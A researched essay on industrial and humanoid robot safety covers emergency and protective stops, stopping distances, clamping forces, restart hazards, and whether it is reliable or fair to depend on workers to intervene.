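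The result depends heavily on the assumed approach speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard's values for placing such sensors as 1.6 metres per second for someone walking and 2 for a reaching hand. The higher value would add 16 cm to the gearbox distance at full speed. Etherton, in *The Use of Safety Devices and Safety Controls*, a handbook chapter from the 1980s, gives 1.6 or 2.5 metres per second for hands, depending on whether they start from rest, and notes that researchers could not always reproduce these figures. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. That value would reduce the gearbox distance at full speed to 0.69 metres, which would be too short if a worker lunged.

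This calculation is even harder for humanoids, because their stopping time depends on how they are balancing and where they are in their stride. They can also walk towards the person, so the two speeds add up. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore treats its distance as a bound based on the longest measured stop, and does not claim that the distance is certified.

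Sensors can miss people too. Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a camera and a neural network to stop a small robot arm whenever someone came within 80 cm. In the zone closest to the arm, the system correctly placed people in 91.5% of cases. It checked a stream of images, so it might well have caught a person it missed in the next image, but someone walking can get 40 cm closer in a quarter of a second.

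The calculation also assumed a reaction time of 0.028 seconds. In tests, the arm took 0.036 seconds to change speed with one person present and 0.054 seconds with two. The slower time would add about 5 cm to the distance. Both measurements started when the vision system sent its message, so they exclude the time the camera needed to recognise anyone.

More recent systems adjust the distance continuously. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that surrounds each link of an arm with a virtual sphere, which grows as the arm speeds up, and checks every tenth of a second whether a person is inside one. Production took 11% longer than it would have without interventions, a smaller delay than with a conventional system that slows the arm according to distance. A red button doesn't slow production until somebody presses it, so it may look cheaper.

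### Where a worker's own stop is enough

The same calculation gives the highest speed at which the button can protect someone. If a person takes 0.7 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to brake, the person is safe at speeds up to 25 cm per second when 20 cm from the arm, and up to about 38 cm per second when 30 cm away. With the slow reaction of 1.42 seconds, these limits fall to 13 and 20 cm per second. The Japanese figure of 14 cm per second and Beauchamp's 17 cm per second lie within this lower range. The limit of 25 cm per second therefore gives an alert person just enough time at a distance of 20 cm, but a slow or distracted person needs nearly 40 cm.

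To stop the gearbox arm in time at full speed, the worker would need 85 cm of clear space, and more than 1.5 metres in a bad case. Nobody who shares a bench with an arm has that much room. When a person is within reach of an arm moving faster than about 25 cm per second, the arm must either stop automatically or be too weak to injure anyone.

Protecting a colleague who is walking towards the arm is even harder. In the 0.7 seconds a worker takes to press the stop button and the 0.3 seconds the arm takes to brake, the colleague walks 1.6 metres and the arm moves 0.85 metres. The worker would have to react while the colleague and the arm are still almost 2.5 metres apart, when the colleague may not appear to be in danger.

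The button is most useful for problems that build up over several seconds and that a distance sensor cannot detect. If a housing starts to slip in the gripper, or the arm keeps pushing against a jammed part, a worker who is watching and can reach the button has time to stop the robot, even if reacting takes 0.7 seconds or more.

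## What happens when a robot is told to stop, and when does stopping fail to protect?

When a worker hits the red button at the gearbox bench, contacts inside the button open and interrupt a signal to the safety control. The safety control then either uses the motors to slow the arm or cuts their power, and brakes clamp the joints. In most arms, springs press these brakes shut and electricity holds them open, so they also close in a power failure. A scanner that detects a person starts the same sequence through its own input. *Safety manual for robot*, which covers arms made by ABB, describes dedicated safety inputs for both kinds of stop.

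Many stop buttons send their signal over two channels so that one faulty contact can't disable the stop. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* describes a collaborative arm that stops if the two signals don't match.

Pressing a red stop button may not stop the machine a worker wants to stop. ISO (1996) warned that people may confuse active and inactive buttons when a hand-held control unit can be unplugged. Each button also has a span of control, ISO's term for the section of machinery it stops. The button at the gearbox bench might stop the arm but not the conveyor that brings the housings.

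### Three ways to halt an arm

Engineers distinguish three stop categories, which differ mainly in what happens to the power:

| Stop category | Movement | Power to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as it can | Cut at once |
| 1 | The controller slows the arm along its path | Cut when the arm stands still |
| 2 | The controller slows the arm to a halt | Stays on while a safety function monitors the standstill |

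A category 0 stop relies least on the control system, so it can work even when the controller is faulty. But the joints may not slow down together, and the arm can leave its programmed path. If the gearbox arm is passing close to someone's shoulder, the stop could swing the housing into the shoulder.

A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but only if the controller and motors still work. Some robots therefore cut the power after one second even if the arm is still moving. If the motors failed to slow the gearbox arm at all, and no other safety function detected the failure, the arm could travel a metre in that second.

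A category 2 stop, which keeps the power on, suits a bench where people reach in all day. According to OSHA's technical manual for inspectors, keeping the power on lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the electrical switches. If the arm moves during the standstill, the safety control stops it immediately, much like an emergency stop. On the ABB arms, the inputs for emergency and protective stops trigger a category 0 or 1 stop, whichever the installer selects.

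### The button, the scanner and the enabling switch

*Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO's standard for emergency stops, requires an emergency stop to work in every operating mode, override all other functions and need only a single human action to trigger it. It must also be designed so that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing it. A worker who thinks the button might drop a housing on a colleague's foot will hesitate. Designers can remove that worry, but workers may still hesitate because they worry about lost production, which designers can't prevent them from doing.

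A protective stop needs no decision by a person, but it may stop less of the machine than an emergency stop. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that under ISO 10218-2, the part of the standard for installers, an emergency stop ends all hazardous machine functions, while a protective stop ends only those that the safeguard is meant to control.

The 2025 edition also calls for a "normal stop" for uses such as ending a shift. It should halt the machine safely without releasing the load. According to IBF Solutions, one purpose is to keep people from using the emergency stop for routine shutdowns.

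Technicians who program an arm from close by need another kind of stop, because they work inside the space that the fence or scanner normally protects. They hold the dead-man switch described earlier, now usually called an enabling switch, in its middle position. A frightened person may drop the control unit or clench it, so letting go and squeezing hard both stop the arm. With a simple hold-down button, clenching would keep the arm moving.

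The enabling switch mainly protects the person holding it. A colleague on the other side of the arm depends on the holder to notice the danger.

### How often a stop may fail

Performance levels set how reliable each safety function must be. Each level is a range of dangerous failure rates. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it, so a fault that stops the robot for no reason doesn't count. The last column is for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year.

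| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 40 to 400 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 12 to 40 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 4 to 12 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.4 |

The rate applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. Suppose that, per million hours, a scanner has 0.3 dangerous failures, the safety controller 0.1, and the motor controls and brakes 0.4. The total is 0.8, so the chain can reach level d. If the scanner has 0.6 instead, the total is 1.1 and the chain drops to level c, although each part would meet level d by itself. The rate also leaves out injuries that happen when no part has failed, for example because the scanner can't detect someone behind a rack or because an installer set its distance too short.

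ISO 10218 used to require level d for the safety functions of industrial robots generally. The 2025 edition of part 2 sets a default level for each function, including d for the protective stop and only c for the emergency stop. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment, and makers can exceed them, as Techman Robot does by rating the emergency stop on its arm at level d.

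The lower default for the red button fits its role as a backup, even though people press it when something has already gone wrong. The 1996 edition of the emergency-stop standard called the function a "backup measure (e.g. in case of failure)", and the 2015 edition forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, ranks the button below design changes to the machine and technical safeguards because a person has to trigger it. At the gearbox bench, the scanner may have to stop the arm hundreds of times a day, while the button may go unused for months.

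The required level is not lower just because a person triggers the function. A person also operates the enabling switch, and its default is level d. The switch is one of technicians' main protections when they work beside a moving arm with the usual safeguards off.

People rarely press an emergency stop button, so a fault in it can stay hidden until someone needs it. Suppose the button has two dangerous failures per million hours, and staff test it once a year, after 4,000 hours of operation. If nothing else reveals the fault, the average chance that the button will not work when someone presses it is about one in 250. Testing it before every eight-hour shift cuts this to less than one in 100,000.

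The button is far more reliable than the person pressing it, even if it is tested only once a year, because that person may miss a large share of the dangerous movements. Raising the button from level c to level d would therefore hardly change the overall risk.

### When the halted arm is holding someone

A machine is in a safe state when it cannot injure anyone. A robot arm that stops with a worker's hand underneath it is not in a safe state, because its locked joints can keep pressing on the hand.

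ISO 10218-2 sets different force limits for a body part that the robot arm pushes aside and one that it clamps against something solid. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2026) reports that the limit for the back of the hand is 280 newtons if the hand can move away and 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, if it can't.

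Rustler and colleagues estimate the force of an impact as

F = v × √(k ÷ (1/m_R + 1/m_H))

Here v is the arm's speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the moving masses of the robot and the person. They use a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 5.6 kg for a human arm. This example assumes that the gearbox arm and its housing together act like a 10 kg mass. A clamped hand can't recoil, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite, which removes the last term.

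| | Hand free to move | Hand clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Force at 0.25 m/s | 130 N | 217 N |
| Force at 1 m/s | 519 N | 866 N |
| Limit | 280 N | 140 N |
| Highest speed within the limit | 0.54 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

These are rough figures, but they show that even the "reduced speed" of 250 mm per second could be too fast where a hand can get caught. They also leave out any push from the motors after contact. If the brakes lock when the hand is most compressed, much of the force may remain until somebody frees the hand. The standard has separate limits for pressure, which matter for a housing with sharp edges.

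The best remedy is a bench with nowhere to trap a hand. OSHA's manual recommends rounded edges, padding and springs that limit the force. Where clamping remains possible, the emergency-stop standard requires that the stop not hinder the release of trapped people, and it allows the stop to reverse the robot. Reversing is not always safe, since it could drag the hand against another part of the rack. On many robot arms, colleagues can release the brakes and push the arm off, but they have to know how, and a released arm may sag under its own weight.

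Many collaborative arms stop at any contact, even a harmless one. Rustler and colleagues programmed an arm to stop only if it estimated that the force exceeded the limit. Their trials used hanging buckets of stones in place of a free human arm, and a force gauge fixed to a table in place of a clamped hand. Productivity was more than 45% higher than when the arm stopped at every touch.

The method depends on knowing in advance which obstacles can move away. A worker's hand may be free one moment and against the rack the next, so a wrong assumption could let the arm keep pushing. The arm's built-in safety controller kept interrupting the experiment, so the researchers covered the gauge with foam, which lowered the measured forces by about 20%.

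### Loads, spinning tools and heat

Cutting the power can cause whatever it was holding up to fall. A magnetic gripper without a backup drops its part, and Leuze warns that a vertical axis without a brake can fall even after the compressed air has been safely shut off. At the welding plant in Helander and Karwan's report, the arm dropped when the power failed.

A dropped load can easily do more damage than one the arm is carrying. A 4 kg housing that falls one metre lands with about 39 joules of energy, nearly 20 times its energy when the arm carries it at full speed. If the colleague's foot is under the gripper, a stop that opens the gripper is worse than not stopping.

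According to the emergency-stop standard, magnetic holders and braking devices may need to keep running after the button is pressed. A designer can also choose a gripper that a spring holds closed and that needs power to open, so it keeps hold of its load when power is cut. But this makes clamping harder to deal with, because the gripper also stays shut on a trapped finger.

A stopped arm may carry a tool that is still dangerous. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 for robot makers, leaves the hazards of welding, laser cutting and machining to the designer of the whole application, because the maker of an arm does not know what tool a customer will attach. If the gearbox arm held a grinding wheel that took ten seconds to run down, someone could reach the wheel while it was still spinning. The designer can brake the wheel or keep a guard locked until the wheel stops. The emergency-stop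 standard also permits a set shutdown sequence, so a tool could back out of the part before its motor stops.

Stopping a robot does not remove heat. A welding tip stays hot after the current is off, so the worker still needs a shield, gloves or time for the tip to cool. OSHA's manual usually ranks protective gear among the least effective measures, but says it can be the best choice for heat.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

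A two-legged robot has to keep working to stay upright. An earlier model of Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, weighed about 65 kg and stood about 1.75 metres tall. If a robot of that weight falls and its centre of gravity drops 80 cm, the fall releases about 510 joules, roughly 250 times the energy of the moving gearbox housing. The robot may also hit someone standing well beyond the reach of its arms.

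Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of the robot Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but when the controller lost communication with the robot, the robot fell, which created a new danger. Engineers later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop. When someone presses the button, Digit's motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

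A controlled stop still depends on the balance control that carries it out. The gearbox arm's safety control can cut the power whatever the software is doing, and the brakes will hold. If a humanoid's balance software is faulty, cutting the power makes the robot fall, and leaving the power on lets the faulty software keep controlling it. The onboard controller can override a bad decision about where to walk more easily than it can replace failed balance control.

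Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and kept every Digit it had deployed behind physical barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which is designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Sitting is closer to a safe state than standing still because a seated robot would fall a shorter distance.

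Agility aims for its robot to share a space with people at a safe distance, a more modest goal than working in contact with them. In September the company was operating at nine customer sites, including those of the parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturer. Its robots had logged more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safely a humanoid works beside people. Claims Journal notes that legged robots remain less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones.

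Other deployments may grow quickly. China aims to have humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and to be able to deploy 10,000 of them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The industry ministry has drafted a plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, including some on safety.

No existing international standard fully covers these machines in factories. ISO 10218 leaves out the hazards of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial settings. ISO cited these gaps as its reason for proposing a new standard and noted that such robots were already in use.

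The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. By June 2026 it had reached the committee stage, where experts review and comment on the text. A wider enquiry and further votes normally follow before publication. ISO's project entry, *Robotics*, describes the standard as covering robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". That includes wheeled and four-legged machines as well as humanoids. The draft covers only the robot itself, and ISO plans a separate part on installing it in a workplace. Work on a European version began in March 2026, according to *Robotics*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN.

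Engineers also need an agreed way to measure how close a robot is to falling. The Robot Report wrote that a study group of more than 60 people has called for such measures, along with test methods and standards for how a robot should respond to a fall. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found growing interest in controllers that cope with falls and broken parts, but researchers were slow to adopt the main safety standards. Until ISO finishes its work, makers have to argue that their own designs are safe without a common test.

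### Starting again

After an emergency stop, the arm must stay still until someone deliberately releases the button and then gives a separate start command. If releasing the button were enough, a worker who only wanted to clear the alarm could set the arm moving towards a colleague who was still pulling out a jammed part. Techman Robot tells users to check for hazards before they release the button, and the start command gives them another chance to look.

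Under the emergency-stop standard, an emergency stop does not count as a way of preventing unexpected start-up. A worker who presses the button and climbs into the cell is relying on everyone else to leave the button alone. Anyone can release it and press start, much as the colleague at Ottogi SF pressed reset.

Protective stops can be riskier in this respect, because some end by themselves. Techman Robot lets the installer choose between manual and automatic resumption. With automatic resumption, the gearbox arm restarts as soon as the scanner no longer detects anyone, so nobody has to restart it by hand 300 times a shift. Under OSHA's manual, this is acceptable only where detection continues throughout the stop and the space is certain to be empty.

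The manual describes an accident in which a sensor worked correctly but gave the wrong signal. A service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the beam reached the sensor again, the robot resumed its program, and the arm struck the worker. The sensor detected that the beam was clear, but it couldn't detect whether anyone was still in the cell.

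Like an interlocked door, a light curtain across the entrance can't detect someone already inside. The robot therefore has to stay stopped until a person outside presses reset, and that person has to know that the cell is empty. Designers usually place the reset button out of reach from inside, at a spot with a view of the whole cell, but a pallet or another machine can block the view. OSHA notes that more factories now use cameras to see inside the cell.

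A scanner or pressure mat inside the cell can block a restart for as long as it detects someone. Microsoft's safety rules require a mat to respond to 30 kg on a disc 8 cm wide, anywhere on its surface. Such a mat should detect a standing adult, but not someone who has climbed onto the machine, like the man in Layne's study who was looking for tools on top of a robot. A scanner usually covers a flat layer at a fixed height and can't detect anyone behind a solid object. At the gearbox bench, it might miss a worker crouching behind the rack to find a dropped screw.

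The first movement after a restart may also be unfamiliar. An arm with a fixed program continues from where it stopped, but a learned controller may compute a new movement from the current camera image. If the worker has moved a housing during the stop, the arm may start in a different direction.

Lockout works without detecting anyone, provided that each person who enters fits a personal padlock and keeps the only key. If two people go in, the energy supply stays off until both have removed their locks. In one case in OSHA's manual, a maintenance worker was servicing a robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. A lock would have kept the power off, and in a properly designed system, the arm would not have moved even if the power had come back on.

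Locking off a machine's electricity supply does not remove the energy stored in it. A raised arm can still fall, and springs, capacitors and air cylinders can stay charged. A humanoid or mobile robot carries its own battery, so it still has power when the wall supply is locked off, and staff need a way to isolate the robot itself. They also have to keep other robots in the fleet from driving into the area.

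Some repairs need the power on, such as when a technician must watch the arm move to find a fault. For these, OSHA's manual calls for manual mode, in which some of the usual safeguards may be inactive and the technician depends on low speed and the enabling switch. Locks also protect only the workers who fit them, and the short jobs that killed many of the workers in Layne's study, such as clearing a jam, can take less time than locking off the power.

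## Do workers step in, and is it fair to rely on them?

A reliable stop button protects people only if the worker beside it presses it. The worker at the gearbox bench may have stopped watching the robot arm months ago, or may see the danger but hesitate because the line is already behind schedule.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers automate work because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is watching for faults. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

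Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where watching was a large part of the job. The gearbox worker is busy fitting housings and looks at the arm only now and then, with less reason to look up after each uneventful trip it makes.

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) measured how waiting affects people who supervise an automated system. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people reacted more slowly after longer waits. The researchers estimated that the longest wait added about a quarter of a second compared with the shortest. In that time, the gearbox arm can travel 25 cm at full speed. Accuracy did not fall after long waits, but this excludes the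 roughly 10% of changes that people did not answer.

The volunteers' reactions did not slow over the 90 minutes, although they blinked more often and for longer, which suggests they became less alert. They had a break halfway, and a change came every 35 seconds on average, far more often than a dangerous movement at the gearbox bench. This may explain why the results seem to contradict the half-hour limit.

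Even alert people can become complacent and stop checking a machine because their checks have never found a problem. Harvard's D3 institute describes a field experiment in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés with the help of AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its preferred candidate automatically. The result applies only loosely to factory workers, because recruiters have far more time to think than someone beside a moving robot arm. Still, it suggests that halving a robot's errors may not halve the number missed by the person checking it.

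Skill fades as well. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and has to take over when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills operators had learned by running them manually, which the next generation would not have. A meta-analysis cited in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) supports part of this. It found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people worse at taking over after a failure. Strauch's 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, found the problems she had raised still unresolved three and a half decades later.

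Pressing a red button takes little skill, so this loss would mostly affect the gearbox worker's other tasks. Someone who fitted housings by hand for ten years can spot a bad flange at a glance, while a newcomer who has only received housings from the arm may miss it. Releasing the brakes to free a trapped hand also takes practice.

Bainbridge saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that a company installed because it decides better than they do. People can't follow its calculations as it works, so they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

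### Leaving the check to the robot

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this also happens when the partner is a robot.

Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each picture appeared blurred, and the students used a mouse to move a small window of sharp focus across it. This let the researchers record how much of each picture the students uncovered and how long they took. About half worked alone. The researchers told the others that a robot arm on the far side of a partition had already inspected the boards, and showed them its red marks. The robot's inspection was simulated. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the pictures but left out five defects in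 the last quarter.

People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working with the robot found 3.3, so the second group missed more than twice as many. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of each picture they uncovered. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues think people in the robot group looked at the defects without really taking them in, which a supervisor watching them would probably not have noticed.

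The evidence is only moderately strong. The reported probability of such a gap arising by chance is 2.9%, but this seems to come from a test for a difference in one direction only, and the more usual two-sided test would give 6% or 7%. The experiment also can't distinguish loafing from complacency, because the robot was a partner and also made no mistakes until the last quarter.

Even so, the result shows the risk of counting a person as an independent second check. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects. If people had checked its work as well as they searched alone, about 8 in every 1,000 defects would have got past both of them. At the rate they achieved, about 18 would, so a designer who assumed full attention would underestimate the remaining errors by more than half. That is still far fewer than the roughly 200 in 1,000 that a person missed alone, so a half-attentive check is worth having.

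Later experiments have used human or AI partners instead of robots, with mixed results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people inspected images one after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Those who could not see the marks showed no sign of loafing. In both cases, pairs found more targets than people working alone. *Idle Minds* (2025) reports that the effect of AI teammates on loafing varied with how people perceived the AI's presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge.

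### Pressure to keep going

A worker who notices something wrong may still not stop the robot. In *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025) asked 40 students to assemble keyboards with a robot arm, with a limit of seven and a half minutes for each. One group could only pause the arm, a second could also change its speed and take over some of its tasks, and a third could do all of this and rewrite its program. The researchers programmed the arm to fetch some wrong keys and watched whether the students used them.

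| What people could change | Number of people | Dealt correctly with most of the planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only | 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Pause, speed and tasks | 13 | 4 of 11 |
| Pause, speed, tasks and program | 12 | 8 of 11 |

Hardly anyone paused the arm. In the group that could only pause it, three people did so once or twice each, and ten said afterwards that this option was very limited. In the second group, 12 of 13 people sped the arm up. They then had to hurry to keep up, paid less attention to their surroundings and often missed the arm's mistakes. They had a deadline and a foreman who encouraged them to improve their results, though nobody had ordered them to go faster.

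The third group did best, partly because some of its members found the step that fetched the wrong keys and deleted it. Six people in that group didn't change the program because they felt short of time. The groups were small, and because a wrong key can't hurt anyone, the experiment is better evidence about people's attention than about their courage. It does suggest that giving workers control over a robot's pace won't protect them if output is what counts, because they may use that control to put themselves under more strain.

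Pressure also affects when stopping seems worthwhile. In the earlier calculation for the gearbox bench, which counted everyone's losses, the share of missed dangers rose with the loss from a wrong stop. A worker whose manager complains about every needless stop, and who is not in the robot arm's way, bears much of the loss from a false alarm and little of the harm from a missed danger. Most people care about a colleague's hand, but a needless stop will almost certainly bring a complaint, while letting the robot continue may not injure anyone.

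### Who should hold the button?

The operators in the *Somatic Safety* workshops had no production target, and watching the robot was their main task. They still found danger hard to judge. During one improvisation, a dancer turned their back on the moving arm and crouched beneath it, and the arm lightly touched their back. The person with the stop button tensed up, hand hovering, but did not press it. They suspected the dancer was taking the risk on purpose, and the dancer later described the improvisation as one of their nicest moments with the robot.

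At the same workshop, the operator who stopped an arm close to a dancer's thigh said "sorry" as she did so. She was unsure whether she had pressed the button properly, and said she had worried about interrupting a dancer who was enjoying the work. She was right to stop the robot, because it was replaying a movement that had been recorded on the other arm and loaded by mistake. If people apologise for a correct stop in a dance studio, they may well be more reluctant to stop a robot in a factory.

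Afterwards, the team discussed whether the button should go to an expert in robots or an expert in dance. A factory has a similar choice between a technician who knows the arm and an experienced fitter who knows what a colleague is about to do. One participant remarked that people watching from different places have "different stopping points". If everyone had a button, the most cautious person would decide, but each person might also be more inclined to leave the decision to someone else. Cymek cites a study of an automated chemical plant in which two people together did not check significantly more of the system's decisions than one person alone.

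Authority to stop a robot is separate from authority to direct the work. *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (Gombolay et al., 2015) found that a robot could allocate tasks more efficiently than a person, and that people preferred to let it do so. Letting the robot schedule the work may be sensible, but a gearbox worker who follows a robot arm's plan all day might find it harder to overrule the arm when a movement looks wrong.

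### Safeguards that people defeat

Some workers bypass a machine's safeguards so that it keeps running when it should stop. *GERMANY* (2022), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks across Europe, reports on a survey of 840 German safety specialists between late 2019 and summer 2022. The survey found tampering, sometimes permanent, on more than a quarter of all machines, and company management mostly tolerated it. The survey attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to tampering, some of them fatal.

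These figures come from a questionnaire answered by specialists and cover machines in general, so the share for robots could be higher or lower. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, cites an earlier study, from 2006, in which people had bypassed over a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines. The two results don't show that bypassing has declined, because the 2006 result is a share of safeguards in one industry, while the newer one is a share of machines across many industries.

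For the earlier study, researchers surveyed about a thousand experts and examined about 200 machines, according to DGUV's summary. Most of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, so old equipment was not the main reason for defeating safeguards. DGUV also reported that some suppliers had told customers how to defeat them.

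Poorly designed safeguards give people a reason to bypass them. KAN (2012), the German commission that represents occupational safety in the writing of standards, said that safeguards that block the user's view or limit the pace of work are a continual incentive to do so. At the gearbox bench, suppose the scanner stops the arm 300 times a shift and each stop lasts four seconds. The worker loses 20 minutes a day to a device that has never, as far as they can tell, prevented an injury. If the manager still expects full output, the worker has a strong reason to bypass the scanner, and the manager has a reason not to ask how the target was met.

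### When the nearest person takes the blame

Philosophers commonly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have changed it. A worker beside a robot often has too little knowledge and too little control. A learned controller may give no recognisable sign of its next move, and at full speed the gearbox arm can arrive before even an alert person can stop it. A legal right to leave dangerous work doesn't help when the danger lasts less than a second. It is unfair to blame workers for not stepping in if they could neither foresee the movement nor prevent it.

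The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the human operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation. Some of the Korean accidents may be cases of this kind, since Lee and colleagues attributed most of them to unsafe behaviour.

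Workers may also blame themselves. In one experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people rated their own responsibility in a scenario about discrimination in bank lending. Those teamed with an AI rated themselves 48 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 for those teamed with another person. The difference is small, but it runs against the common worry that people use the machine to avoid responsibility. It also means that when an injured worker says "it was my fault", the statement is weak evidence that they could have prevented the accident.

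Some workers are still at fault under this argument. Suppose a worker sees a housing slipping from the gripper above a colleague's foot, has several seconds and a button within reach, and does nothing because the shift is nearly over. That worker knew about the danger and could have acted.

It is harder to judge someone who would have known if they had been looking. Someone who watches a film beside the arm has chosen not to look, but people's attention generally drifts after two hours of watching, and the manager who gave them that job could have predicted it. Similarly, a worker who disables a scanner knows what they are doing, but so does a manager who tolerates it to keep output up, and the manager is under less pressure and has more power to change the bench.

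### What workers notice that designers miss

Even if workers are an unreliable safeguard, keeping them out of the robot's decisions would leave the factory relying on designers, who also make mistakes. Bainbridge considered designers' errors a major source of operating problems. She also observed that written procedures can't cover every situation, so operators have to fill the gaps. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

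Both experiments with robot arms support this. In Wolffgramm and colleagues' third group, beginners improved a program that engineers had written, and some removed a fault from it. In the dance workshops, the team had put soft furniture around the robot for safety, but the furniture may have made it harder for the dancer to get away from the arm. The two arms looked identical, but one had less space around it, so a movement that was harmless on the other arm was dangerous on that one. Someone in the room can see such a difference, but the arm's manufacturer cannot.

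Workers' judgement can also fail. Two people in Wolffgramm and colleagues' experiment changed the robot arm's program without help, and the arm then missed keys or stopped in unexpected places. A gearbox worker who adjusted the arm's path to suit one task could make it less predictable for the next shift.

The arguments for trusting workers' local judgement and against blaming them are compatible, because they mostly concern different events. A worker who knows the bench is well placed to notice a cracked flange, an oily batch or a path that has been drifting closer for a week, but not to catch one rare, fast movement while tightening a bolt. A factory can therefore rely on workers to notice problems that develop slowly, as long as it listens to them, without counting on them to prevent a sudden blow. KAN similarly holds that manufacturers must not rely solely on the operator to ensure that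 a safeguard is used properly.

### Meaningful human control

If the worker at the bench can't control every movement, someone else has to answer for what the arm does. The idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, concerns how people can remain in control of a machine, and responsible for it, when they are not operating it directly. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) builds on two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018.

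The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and the tracing condition requires at least one person to both understand what the system can do and answer for it.

At the gearbox bench, the scanner meets part of the tracking condition without anyone pressing a button. People have a good reason for not wanting the arm to hit them, and the scanner makes the arm respond to that reason faster than any worker could. Other reasons may have no effect on the arm. Suppose a batch of housings has sharp edges, and the worker slows down to avoid cutting their hands. No sensor registers why the worker has slowed, so the arm keeps bringing housings at the old pace and the worker starts to rush. The arm is responding to the production schedule rather than to the worker's good reason for taking longer, even though no safety function has failed.

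Tracing is harder to satisfy, because several people each have part of the knowledge and part of the power:

| Person | What they are likely to understand | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The parts, the bench and the arm's habits | Whether the arm stops now |
| Production manager | Output, staffing and past complaints | The pace, the breaks and the response to needless stops |
| Installer | The scanner, the speed limits and the layout | The limits within which the arm may move |
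| Developer of the learned controller | The training data and the test results | How the arm chooses parts and paths |

The worker is the most likely to be blamed but can change the least. The developer can change how the arm chooses but may never have seen the bench. Even within one company, the people who choose a robot and the people who use it may want different things from it. In *Using vs. Purchasing Industrial Robots*, Hostettler (2024) interviewed eight operators and six decision-makers at two Swiss metalworking firms and found that the groups focused on different things. Tracing would fail at the gearbox bench if the manager took the installer's word that the arm was safe, the installer took the developer's, and the developer assumed a worker would be watching.

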